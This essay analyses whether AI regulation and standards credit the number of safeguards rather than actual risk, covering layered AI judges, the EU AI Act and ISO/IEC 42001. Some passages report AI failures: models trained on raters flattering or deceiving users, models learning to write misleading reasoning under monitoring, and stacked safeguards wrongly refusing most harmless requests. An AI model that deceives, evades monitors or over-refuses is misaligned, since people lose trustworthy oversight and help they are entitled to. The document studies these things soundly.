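Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, by asking which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. For example, a model might learn early in training to fake good behaviour, or judging an answer might be no easier than producing it. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, from another AI, or from a weaker supervisor. These three are cheap and fit easily into current practice, but they share almost all their failure conditions. In their table, Dung and Mai list five of the seven conditions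 as threats to all three.

Other combinations look better. AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, shares only one clear failure condition with representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal states. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from existing ones, even if it fails more often on its own. A rule that rewarded firms for the number of safeguards would instead push them towards cheap techniques similar to the ones they already have.

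Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. Two techniques that can fail under the same condition won't necessarily both fail every time it occurs, so the table does not give a beta factor.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap directly for safeguards that review an AI agent's actions before it carries them out. They included AI models acting as judges and one set of fixed rules. Two of the judges each missed about one dangerous action in ten. Together they missed about one in twenty, compared with about one in a hundred expected if their misses were independent. Pairing one of those judges with the fixed rules brought the miss rate close to that expected from independent safeguards. Some of the overlap between judges arises because some cases are hard for any judge, but Yang could not determine how much.

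Adding rules cut the rule layer's own misses by a fifth, but the full set of safeguards caught nothing new, because the AI judges already caught those cases. A much cruder list of rules missed most dangerous actions when used alone, yet it caught a few that a group of three judges missed. Test scores for separate safeguards, which a firm would naturally include in its documentation, were therefore a poor guide to what each safeguard added to the others.

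The results also depended on how Yang counted cases that a safeguard referred to a human. Treating these referrals as failures instead of successes reversed five conclusions. A hospital has to make the same choice if its software refers doubtful prescriptions to a pharmacist who isn't on duty.

Yang used written test cases, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards, and did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. The rules also missed about half the dangerous actions in a field they were not designed for, so even an independent layer can be weak. AI safeguards may also overlap more in future. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research which found that AI models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

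### Safeguards that create hazards

Every safeguard is one more part that can break or interact with the rest of the system in ways its designers did not expect. In the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit, engineers added a metal plate as a safety measure. In 1966 the plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied this reasoning to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 2001 attacks, many people wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan pointed out that guards might help thieves, so each new one adds a possible insider. If each guard had a one in a thousand chance of being corrupt (an invented figure), a site with 10 guards would have about a 1 per cent chance of employing at least one corrupt guard, and a site with 50 almost 5 per cent. More guards could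 still be worthwhile if outside attack was the larger danger, so the two risks need to be compared.

Once several safeguards are in place, the benefit of adding another is often close to the harm it could cause. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prescriptions are dangerous. With β at 20 per cent, a fourth layer in the dosing software would stop about one more dangerous prescription for every 2.1 million prescriptions written. If the new layer crashed or delayed treatment often enough to injure two patients over the same number of prescriptions, it would do more harm than good.

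False alarms add up differently from missed cases. A dangerous prescription gets through only if every layer misses it, but a single layer is enough to hold up a safe one. Suppose each layer wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe prescriptions, independently of the others. The remaining figures, also invented, are per 100,000 prescriptions:

| | Dangerous prescriptions flagged | Safe prescriptions flagged |
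|---|---|---|
| One layer | 90 | 4,995 |
| Three layers (β = 20%) | 98 | about 14,250 |

The two extra layers flag 8 more dangerous prescriptions and more than 9,000 more safe ones. If the extra alarms led doctors to dismiss a tenth of the genuine warnings, the three layers would stop 88 dangerous prescriptions, two fewer than a single layer whose warnings doctors always followed.

Safeguards meant to make AI systems refuse harmful requests can also block harmless ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) found that seven safeguards combined around a small, older model wrongly refused 83 per cent of harmless test requests, compared with the 60 per cent predicted from measuring each safeguard separately. Some wrongful refusals, such as declining to write a poem, are only a nuisance, but someone could die if a system refuses to explain the signs of an overdose.

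Other side effects are specific to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a dozen technical safeguards and finds a drawback to almost every one. Training a model to please human raters can make it flatter users or deceive them. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can damage its other abilities. Developers can monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but if they also train the model to make that reasoning look harmless, it can learn to write misleading reasoning. The monitor would still run and appear in the documentation, but it would be less informative.

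Some safeguards mainly move the burden to other people. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the controls that scientific journals and conferences have adopted against misuse of AI. These controls can lead to false accusations against honest authors, create checking work for reviewers, and put confidential manuscripts at risk. Wang and colleagues caution that neither adoption nor good benchmark results show that a safeguard has a net benefit.

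### Safeguards that change behaviour

People may be less careful because they know a safeguard exists. Sagan described two forms of this. In "social shirking", each guard or inspector assumes somebody else will catch the problem. In "overcompensation", an organisation feels safer and takes on more risk.

Economists have argued about overcompensation since Sam Peltzman published *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the safety devices that American law required in cars. Peltzman concluded that the devices had not reduced deaths, because other changes, including riskier driving, had offset almost all of the benefit. Data over time suggested that the devices had saved some people inside cars but that more pedestrians had died, although comparisons between states did not show this pattern.

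Later evidence is mixed. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared seat belt use across the United States and found that belts reduced total deaths, although they saved fewer lives than the government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that people who wore belts drove less carefully. By contrast, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that professional stock car drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer.

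These findings are compatible. A racing driver knows exactly how well the car protects its occupant and can win money by driving faster, whereas a commuter gains little from taking a corner faster. Behaviour therefore seems most likely to cancel out a safeguard when people know about the protection and benefit from taking more risk. The seat belt evidence gives no reason to assume that behaviour always cancels out a safeguard.

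Like racing drivers, AI developers know their own safeguards and compete on performance. Robert Trager and co-authors have modelled developers that choose how much effort to put into safety and how much into performance, where higher performance makes a system harder to keep safe. In such a model, a discovery that makes safety easier to achieve reduces the risk from any given system, but it also lets developers build more powerful systems at the same level of risk. Under some conditions the second effect is larger and total risk rises. These models show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

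A safeguard can also lead to wider use. Suppose a new safeguard halves the injuries from the dosing software, from 20 to 10 per 100,000 patients, and hospitals respond by using it for 300,000 patients a year instead of 100,000. The software now injures 30 people a year instead of 20. Whether this is worse depends on how many of the additional 200,000 patients would have been injured without the software. If doctors working alone would have injured 50 of them, total injuries fall from 70 to 30. If these were simple cases in which doctors would have injured only 4, total injuries rise from 24 to 30.

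Human oversight is especially vulnerable to changes in behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that people who supervise AI systems tend to trust them too much, which researchers call automation bias. A doctor who starts from the software's recommendation is also not an independent safeguard, because the doctor is most likely to accept the software's mistakes when they are plausible.

### Safeguards that accumulate

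Some safeguards remain in place for years without affecting risk. *Safety clutter*, by Andrew Rae and colleagues (2018), defines clutter as procedures, documents and roles that organisations maintain for safety but that do not make the work safer. It describes clutter from duplicating measures, applying them too widely, and specifying them in too much detail. For instance, a hospital might fill in the same risk form for two departments, or give a change to its dosing software's logo the same review as a change to the dose limits.

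Safeguards are easier to add than to remove. A manager who introduces a new form after an accident appears to be addressing the problem, but one who abolishes a form may get the blame for the next accident, even if the form would not have prevented it. The number of safeguards a firm has may therefore reflect its age and past accidents more than its present risk.

*Regulatory Overload* (Hale, Borys and Adams, 2011) describes the same process in government. Regulators risk more blame for missing a new problem than for controlling an old one too tightly, so they add new rules on top of existing ones. Hale and colleagues cite studies of large organisations which found that nuclear and railway rules were less effective because there were so many of them. They also give the example of a warning label about a minor risk, which may help on its own but can increase overall risk if it distracts people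 from more important warnings.

Accumulated rules also take up the time of people who could be looking for new dangers. Some companies told an Australian inquiry that compliance took up to 25 per cent of their senior managers' time. Hale and colleagues add that a heavily regulated firm may replace experts with cheaper staff who follow rules, and so lose the people best able to handle situations the rules do not cover.

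This evidence has limits. Companies that complain about regulation have a reason to overstate its burden, and time spent on compliance may also make work safer. The paper came from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation. Its authors found little empirical work on how the volume of safety, health and environmental rules affects companies. It is also hard to know which measures are clutter, because some, such as fire drills, look useless until there is an emergency.

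### The case for layers

A second safeguard can still help when it often fails alongside the first, so these findings don't mean that firms should rely on one good safeguard. With β at 20 per cent, a second layer cut the share of missed cases from 10 to 2.64 per cent. Yang's second AI judge halved the number of missed actions, even though the two judges' errors overlapped heavily.

Different layers can also protect against different problems. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that checks on what an AI agent does cannot fully make up for corrupted information the agent received earlier, so it needs protection at most stages of its work. Bengio and colleagues recommend layers because each safeguard has gaps. They report that attempts to bypass safeguards have become less successful, although many still succeed.

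Layers of safeguards are also useful against hazards that nobody has identified. An estimate of net risk covers only the dangers that analysts thought to include. Limiting which other systems a firm's AI can reach, for example, might stop a failure that no one predicted, but the estimate would not include that benefit. A regulator who requires some redundancy without being able to show its benefit may reasonably be allowing for gaps in the analysis.

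A count can also be informative when few safeguards are in place. In the example with β at 20 per cent, the first layer stops 90 per cent of dangerous prescriptions and the second stops another 7.4 per cent, but the third adds 0.6 per cent and the fourth less than 0.05 per cent. An inspector who finds one firm with no protection against overdoses and another with two working safeguards can reasonably conclude that the firm with two is safer. The difference between Firm A's twenty safeguards and Firm B's eight is much weaker evidence of which firm is safer.

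### When a count tracks risk

A count of safeguards tracks risk only if the systems are about equally dangerous before anyone adds safeguards. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who compared those models with weaker ones would find more safeguards on the more dangerous systems.

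The safeguards must also be of similar quality and fail for different reasons. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from a model's training data can make the model ten times as resistant to later tampering as defences added after training, but a count gives both the same weight. Using different kinds of safeguards reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes this point about cars that combine sensors based on different physical principles, where some conditions can still affect several sensors at once.

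A count is also more reliable if the safeguards still work in daily use, cause few side effects, and have not led anyone to use the system more widely or less carefully. An inspector can investigate some of this without estimating the system's total risk. Firm A could switch off one safeguard at a time in a test environment and record which dangerous prescriptions get past the rest. If removing any one of twelve safeguards makes no difference, the twelve may duplicate one another or protect against dangers missing from the test. The firm would have to remove them together to find out whether they matter as a group.

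## What the EU AI Act gives credit for

The main credit the EU AI Act gives is permission to sell. A provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system and markets it under their own name) cannot sell a high-risk system in the EU without a conformity assessment. If that permission depended on how much risk a system poses, the first premise, that present regimes credit the presence of safeguards, would be false.

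No provider has yet had to complete the procedure. In the Digital Omnibus on AI, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The evidence so far consists of the wording of the law, its supporting standards, and a trial of the procedure by researchers in Graz.

### From the requirements to the CE mark

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the triage software itself, covering risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the hospital, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the firm that makes the software to run a quality management system, with written policies and procedures on at least 13 subjects, from design control and data management to incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers.

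| Step | What it involves | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the system (Articles 9 to 15) | Building and testing the software to meet them | The provider |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Written procedures on 13 subjects | The provider or a notified body |
| Technical file (Article 11) | Documents showing that the software meets the requirements | The provider or a notified body |
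| Declaration of conformity (Article 47) | A signed statement that the software complies, followed by the CE mark | The provider signs and takes responsibility |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collecting and analysing data on how the software performs | The provider, with national authorities able to investigate |

*Article 43* determines who carries out the conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, it prescribes "internal control", which the provider carries out without anyone outside the firm. These areas include hiring, policing, asylum and essential services, the last of which covers triage. Under *Annex VI*, the provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and examines its own technical file to see whether the software meets the requirements. It also confirms that its development process and monitoring match the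 file.

The eighth area is biometrics, which includes emotion recognition. A provider in this area may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws, which often involves a notified body too. The Omnibus added that the product procedure takes priority when a system falls under both one of the eight areas and a product law. Triage software would therefore follow the device procedure if it counts as a medical device, and would otherwise need no outside assessment.

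A notified body also starts with documents. Under *Annex VII*, it examines the quality management system and the technical file, and can see the training and test data where relevant. It can demand more tests and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. But it gets access to the trained model only after every other reasonable way of checking has failed. After approval, it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

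*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into 87 separate duties, which four raters with backgrounds in AI sorted by type. Most of the duties require the provider to run a process or produce a document. For example, the instructions for use must include the provider's contact details. Only a minority directly address a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data.

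Proposed methods of checking compliance have a similar balance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the law to 66 verification methods. Thirteen test how the data, the model or the finished system behaves, and the other 53 check governance, documents, procedures and built-in safeguards. One of the 53 checks that the firm has appointed an independent ethics committee or officer, so Firm A's ethics board would count in its favour. Only one of the nine risk-management methods is a test, and it looks for anomalies and new hazards rather than estimating overall residual risk.

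The 66 methods are a proposal, and some come from audit manuals and ethics guidelines that go beyond the Act's requirements. Counting duties has the same weakness as counting safeguards, because one demanding duty can matter more than many easy ones.

### A test of the whole system

Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Paragraph 4 requires these measures to take account of how the Act's requirements interact. This arguably covers a human check that satisfies the oversight requirement but delays urgent treatment.

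Paragraph 5 requires the measures to bring both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". Paragraph 8 requires testing before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The provider therefore has to decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results.

The two parts of paragraph 5 can lead to different results. Suppose the triage provider accepts serious harm to at most 20 patients per 100,000 from any single hazard, and at most 30 per 100,000 from all hazards combined. These limits are invented, as are the harm figures in the table, which come from the earlier triage example.

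| Arrangement | Missed cases | Wrong routing | Delay | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 | Fails on missed cases |
| AI with a full second check | 18 | 6 | 9 | 33 | Fails on the total |
| AI with a selective check | 20 | 6 | 1 | 27 | Passes |

A provider that assessed each hazard separately would accept the full second check, since each hazard stays within its limit. But that system fails the test of overall residual risk, even though it has one more safeguard than the AI alone. On paper, then, the Act can rule out a system because its total risk is too high, which a list of safeguards could not do.

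The Omnibus contains another rule that depends on whether safeguards work. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that are not meant for this but can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant modification, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it. The law's explanatory recitals list examples of safeguards, including filters and training a model to refuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently less likely, so a filter that users easily bypass would not qualify.

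### What the test leaves to the provider

Article 9 does not name who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under internal control, the provider does, and the Act sets no level that the provider must meet. If the triage firm had chosen an overall limit of 35 harms instead of 30, the full second check would have passed. The firm also chooses the metrics and thresholds for its tests, which need only be "appropriate to the intended purpose". A rule against changing them after a test gives little protection if they were too easy to meet from the start.

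Paragraph 3 also limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. Read literally, this excludes any risk the provider can do nothing about, however large. The limit is practical, because a software firm cannot hire nurses for an understaffed hospital. But patients face the total risk, whoever can reduce it. Suppose the 9 harms from delay occur because the hospital has too few nurses for the second check. If the provider could reduce the delay by switching to a selective check, the harms would count. If it had no such option, it could argue that they fall outside Article 9. Its total would then be 24, and the arrangement would pass.

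An acceptable total risk is also not enough to pass. The requirements on data, logs, instructions and oversight still apply, so a very safe system without automatic logs cannot lawfully go on sale. These requirements are somewhat flexible, since providers must take their risk management into account when meeting them (Article 8) and human oversight must be in proportion to the system's risk (Article 14). But a provider cannot drop a requirement by proving that its system is safe without it.

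The Omnibus lets the Commission limit specific duties under the Act for AI in products such as medical devices, if the law on those products gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. This credits a level of protection rather than a particular measure. However, the comparison is between two sets of legal duties, so a firm cannot earn the exemption with a good safety record.

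The Act also does not reward a provider for reducing risk below the acceptable level. Triage software that seriously harms 27 patients in every 100,000 would get the same CE mark as software that seriously harms 15, if both met their providers' limits.

### Presumption of conformity and the order of the standards

Standards could supply some of the detail that the Act leaves out. Under Article 40, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write these standards at the Commission's request. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the presumption does not remove the duty to comply, but it shifts the burden of evidence. A provider can point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail. Before the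 Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, independent consultants check whether it covers the legal provisions it is meant to cover.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes EN 18286, on quality management systems, as the first standard published in support of the Act, and says that it helps firms show conformity with Article 17 in particular. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* stresses that "quality" in this standard means compliance with the whole Act. The standard therefore concerns more than customer satisfaction, but following it shows that a firm has suitable procedures, not how much harm its product causes.

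The standard on risk management is unfinished. CEN and CENELEC sent the draft, prEN 18228, to their members for comment in May 2026, and the German standards institute, DIN (2026), took public comments until 11 November. A catalogue entry for *AI Risk Management* (2026) on the standards site iTeh gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Until the Commission cites a final version, a provider can get a presumption that its management system is adequate, but it has no harmonised standard for showing that its product's risk is acceptable.

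The final version is unlikely to specify how much risk is acceptable. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It does include a clause on setting criteria for overall residual risk, another on evaluating that risk, and an annex on acceptable interference with fundamental rights. A provider that followed the standard would have to write down its limits and its reasons for them, which an inspector could then challenge.

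Bisconti and Galisai argue that no general AI standard could set the levels, because the tolerable error depends on the use. A miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the tests and the evidence that providers must produce, and that a separate profile for each sector set the thresholds. For triage, a profile could set the minimum share of urgent patients that the software must recognise. Providers could then no longer choose an easy limit, but someone would have to write and update a profile for each use.

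### Comparison with medical devices

The draft is modelled partly on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and takes some definitions from it. ISO 14971 also lets manufacturers, such as makers of heart monitors, decide what level of risk is acceptable, so it is normal for this kind of standard that the AI draft doesn't set a number.

ISO 14971 is more explicit about countervailing risk. A separate clause in its chapter on risk control requires a manufacturer to review whether its chosen safeguards introduce new hazards or change the risks it has already estimated, and to deal with any new or increased risk. Another clause lets the manufacturer weigh an unacceptable residual risk against the medical benefits if further safeguards are impractical.

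The AI draft's chapter on risk control closely follows the same order, with headings on implementing safeguards, evaluating residual risk and checking that risk control is complete. It has no heading for either of the two ISO clauses, though their requirements could appear under other headings and the draft may still change. In the triage example, a provider that had to ask what new harm the second check might cause would probably find the 9 harms from delay, but one that only had to confirm that the check was in place and reduced missed cases could overlook them. Article 9(4) of the Act comes close to requiring that question, but it refers to the combined effects of legal requirements, and "due consideration" is a weaker duty than a compulsory review of each safeguard.

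### A trial self-certification

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, carried out the kind of self-assessment a provider might do. Their system recognised emotions in faces for an art installation, in which a film changed according to the viewer's expression. They rebuilt an older open-source model and assessed it with a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They covered two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

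The older system's documents reported its accuracy, and the rebuilt version chose the correct one of four emotions about 54 per cent of the time. Testing then showed, as the accuracy figure had not, that its average confidence in its answers was about 27 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent it would have if it treated all four emotions as equally likely. The training images also came with no information about age, sex or race, so nobody could tell whether the system worked worse for some groups.

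Autischer and colleagues then improved the model and its data and repeated the assessment. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent, above the required minimum of 60, and average confidence rose to 79 per cent. The system met the catalogue's criteria on both dimensions, but it was right for only 46 per cent of the faces of people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68 per cent for younger people. The researchers could not find more training images of older people, and they accepted the gap because older people were not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would need fixing before the system could be certified for other uses.

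The trial supports both sides. The catalogue's questions led its users to find faults and fix most of them, as defenders of process requirements would expect. But the people who built the system also decided that its worst result was acceptable. They were open about this and had no product to sell, whereas a firm close to launch would have stronger reasons to make the same decision.

The trial could not show that the system complied with the Act. Fraunhofer's catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the assessment left out four dimensions, some of which carried as much risk as the two it covered. The assessment also measured accuracy rather than harm, so it did not measure overall residual risk. Because emotion recognition belongs to the Act's biometric group and the harmonised standards that would allow internal control do not yet exist, a commercial provider of this system would need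 a notified body if the high-risk duties applied today.

### After the sale

Monitoring after sale is the part of the Act best suited to measuring real harm. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a plan included in the technical file. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. Monitoring the triage software could reveal missed cases that testing did not predict. However, the stated purpose of monitoring is to check that the system still complies, and providers do not have to compare their results with those of nurses or rival products.

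The Omnibus kept the duty to monitor but dropped the original Act's requirement that the Commission adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organisations. Plans will probably differ more as a result, which makes it harder to compare firms' records. The Commission could have used a common template to request comparable injury figures, though this would not have guaranteed them.

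Another rule exempts many older systems from the high-risk duties. If a provider lawfully sells at least one unit before the duties start, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, regardless of the model's risk, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption could discourage improvement, since a firm that significantly redesigns old software to make it safer would have to meet all the duties.

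The Act also has a backstop that depends directly on risk. Under Article 82, a national authority that finds a system compliant but still a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the firm to remove that risk. This is the clearest exception to the first premise, because the authority can act against a firm that has met every requirement. But Article 82 applies only after an authority has investigated a particular system, and it works only as a penalty, so an authority cannot use it to give a safer system easier access to the market.

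### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a model helping people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. The Omnibus's recitals confirm that following the Code does not give a presumption of conformity, although providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance once the Commission has judged it adequate.

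Under the Code, a provider defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. A tier might begin where a model gives a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. The provider explains how it will use the tiers to decide what is acceptable, adds a safety margin, and judges each risk and the overall systemic risk. If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

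This approach is closer to a risk target than to a list of safeguards, because a provider cannot justify a release by showing how many filters it has. But capability is only one part of risk. Two models in the same tier could pose very different risks if one has strong safeguards and the other weak ones, so the provider still has to estimate how well its safeguards work. The provider also sets its own tiers, as the triage firm sets its own limits.

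The Code involves outsiders more often than internal control does. It generally calls for independent evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. This exception slightly rewards relative safety, since a provider has less to do if it can show that its new model is no riskier than the earlier one. Because the earlier model is the baseline, the soundness of the reward depends on how well that model was originally assessed.

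### How far the first premise holds

The premise that the EU AI Act only counts safeguards is at best half true of its text. The Act requires particular measures whatever a system's total risk, but it also requires the total risk to be acceptable, and it lets authorities act against a compliant system that proves dangerous. The Act therefore does test total risk, though Ebers and others who want the law to weigh benefits or compare systems with current practice have a good case that the test is incomplete.

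The premise fits the Act's procedure much better. For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider chooses the limit, runs the tests, reviews its own file and signs the declaration. Nobody else has to see or agree with an estimate of the system's risk before the system is sold. Afterwards, an outsider can most easily check whether the documents exist and match the firm's procedures.

Self-assessment is common in EU product law and does not by itself make a rule ineffective. Toy makers may also declare their own products safe, but authorities can check those declarations against fixed limits. An authority that doubts a triage provider's declaration can demand the file and test the software, but because the provider sets its own limit, the authority would have to argue that the limit was unreasonable.

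## What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework give credit for

No law makes a firm obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or follow the NIST framework. Firms do so because customers, courts or lawmakers may reward them. Whether the first premise holds for these two standards depends on what ISO auditors examine and what rewards others have attached to following the NIST framework.

### From scope to certificate

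Suppose Firm B, whose dosing software has eight safeguards, wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It first decides which parts of its business and which AI systems its management system will cover. It also has to state its role. *ISO 42001* (Gierl, 2026) distinguishes firms that design and train models, firms that supply AI systems to others, and firms that use systems someone else built. Because Firm B builds and sells its software, auditors would concentrate on its training data, testing and monitoring. A hospital that bought the software would instead have to show how its doctors review the recommendations and what its contract lets it demand from Firm B.

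Firm B then estimates how likely each risk is and how serious the consequences would be. A separate impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society, and the firm must consider the results in its risk assessment. The firm therefore has to consider effects on patients, even though the standard's definition of risk also covers threats to the firm's own plans.

Huwyler (2025) points out in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that the standard does not prescribe a method for assessing risk. Many firms use a grid that rates likelihood and severity as low, medium or high. Huwyler cites research that found such grids produce arbitrary and inconsistent results. Two firms could therefore rate the same hazard differently and both conform to the standard.

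After the assessment, Firm B chooses the safeguards it considers necessary, then checks them against the 38 in the standard's Annex A in case it has missed any. Most of the 38 are organisational, such as policies, assigned responsibilities, data records and agreements with suppliers. Firm B records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each safeguard. Its managers then approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.

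The certification body audits the firm in two stages, first reviewing its documents and judging whether it is ready, then checking through interviews and records whether it does what the documents describe. Gierl, who works for the certification body Schellman, writes that auditors start from the Statement of Applicability but also look for evidence from daily work. For human oversight, they want logs, records of cases that staff escalated, and proof that staff have learned to overrule the system. Gierl adds that AI developers often cannot produce a documented bias analysis or trace where their training data came from.

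An audit can therefore find problems that a review of policies would miss. If a hospital's logs showed that its doctors had accepted all of the last 10,000 recommendations, an auditor would have good reason to doubt that anyone was checking them.

### Leaving a safeguard out

A firm can get a certificate without having all 38 safeguards. It may leave one out if its risk assessment shows that the safeguard is unnecessary and no outside rule requires it. For example, if Firm B has no outside suppliers, it can exclude the safeguards that concern them. A firm can also use safeguards that are not on the list. Firm A, with twenty safeguards, therefore gets no better a certificate than Firm B, with eight. Taken literally, the claim that AI regimes reward the number of safeguards is false for ISO/IEC 42001.

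The procedure still makes it easier to include a safeguard than to leave it out. Firm B can include one by naming a risk it addresses, and the safeguard's presence in Annex A suggests that experts thought it useful. To exclude one, the firm has to convince an auditor that the risk is absent, small or already under control. An auditor who disagrees may delay the certificate. If a patient is later injured, the firm's records will show that it considered the safeguard and rejected it. A manager may find it simpler to add another form, which is how the safety clutter that Rae and colleagues describe builds up. Gierl reports that in practice most of the 38 safeguards apply to most organisations.

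The comparison with Annex A also reveals only necessary safeguards that are missing, not safeguards that do more harm than good. In the triage example, the compulsory second human check reduced missed cases but raised total harm. A firm could truthfully justify that check in its Statement of Applicability as a protection against missed cases. The standard does require firms to repeat their risk assessments and reconsider safeguards that prove ineffective, so a careful firm might discover the harm from delay. But the check is effective against the hazard it was meant for, and unlike the medical device standard ISO 14971, ISO/IEC 42001 has no separate step for reviewing what new hazards a safeguard creates.

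### What the certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor certifies a management system, not a model, a product or a level of risk. Dhiman explains that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The auditor checks that Firm B's managers accepted the remaining risk under the firm's own criteria, not that patients or an independent expert would accept it.

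Firm A and Firm B could hold the same certificate even though Firm A's software injures three times as many patients. Firm A might find the audit easier because it has more documentation. The certificate would give a hospital some reason to believe that either firm investigates injuries and assigns someone to deal with them, but it would not help the hospital choose the safer product.

The scope can also mislead buyers. If Firm A included only its appointment software in the management system, it could advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that did not cover its dosing software. A hospital could discover this by reading the scope on the certificate, but it would need the Statement of Applicability to find out which safeguards Firm A had excluded.

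Auditors can certify a firm's management before anyone agrees on how to judge its product. Schlenoff noted in *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit* that no consensus standards for AI agents existed as of February 2026. An auditor could still check whether a firm that makes agents had tested them, kept records and decided who could shut them down. These checks are useful for a new technology, although they don't establish how safe the agents are.

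### Who checks the auditors

The firm seeking a certificate chooses and pays its auditor, which gives certification bodies a commercial reason to be lenient. Accreditation is meant to counter this. An accreditation body, usually a national one, assesses whether a certification body is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what a certification body must demonstrate before it audits AI management systems.

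Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) traces how this arrangement developed. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, and certification bodies began selling certificates roughly 19 months before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. Until then, accreditation bodies assessed the certification bodies against older, more general requirements. Schellman received the first American accreditation in September 2024, and the British certification body BSI received Dutch accreditation that December.

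Early certificates offer different assurance from newer ones, and buyers may not know this. A certificate typically lasts three years, so one from early 2025 could still be valid in 2028. Tesseract Academy stresses that early certificates are not worthless and that the difference does not necessarily mean anyone behaved improperly.

Buyers would also have trouble checking a certificate in public records. BSI announced in November 2025 that UKAS, the British accreditation body, had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. Nine months later, Tesseract Academy searched UKAS's public register and found no mention of the standard. An international database of certificates, IAF CertSearch, does not let users list the certificates that a given body has issued. Tesseract Academy therefore recommends that buyers ask a supplier for three things:

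- the certificate number
- the names of the certification and accreditation bodies, with the date of the accreditation for this particular standard
- the Statement of Applicability, or at least a list of the excluded safeguards

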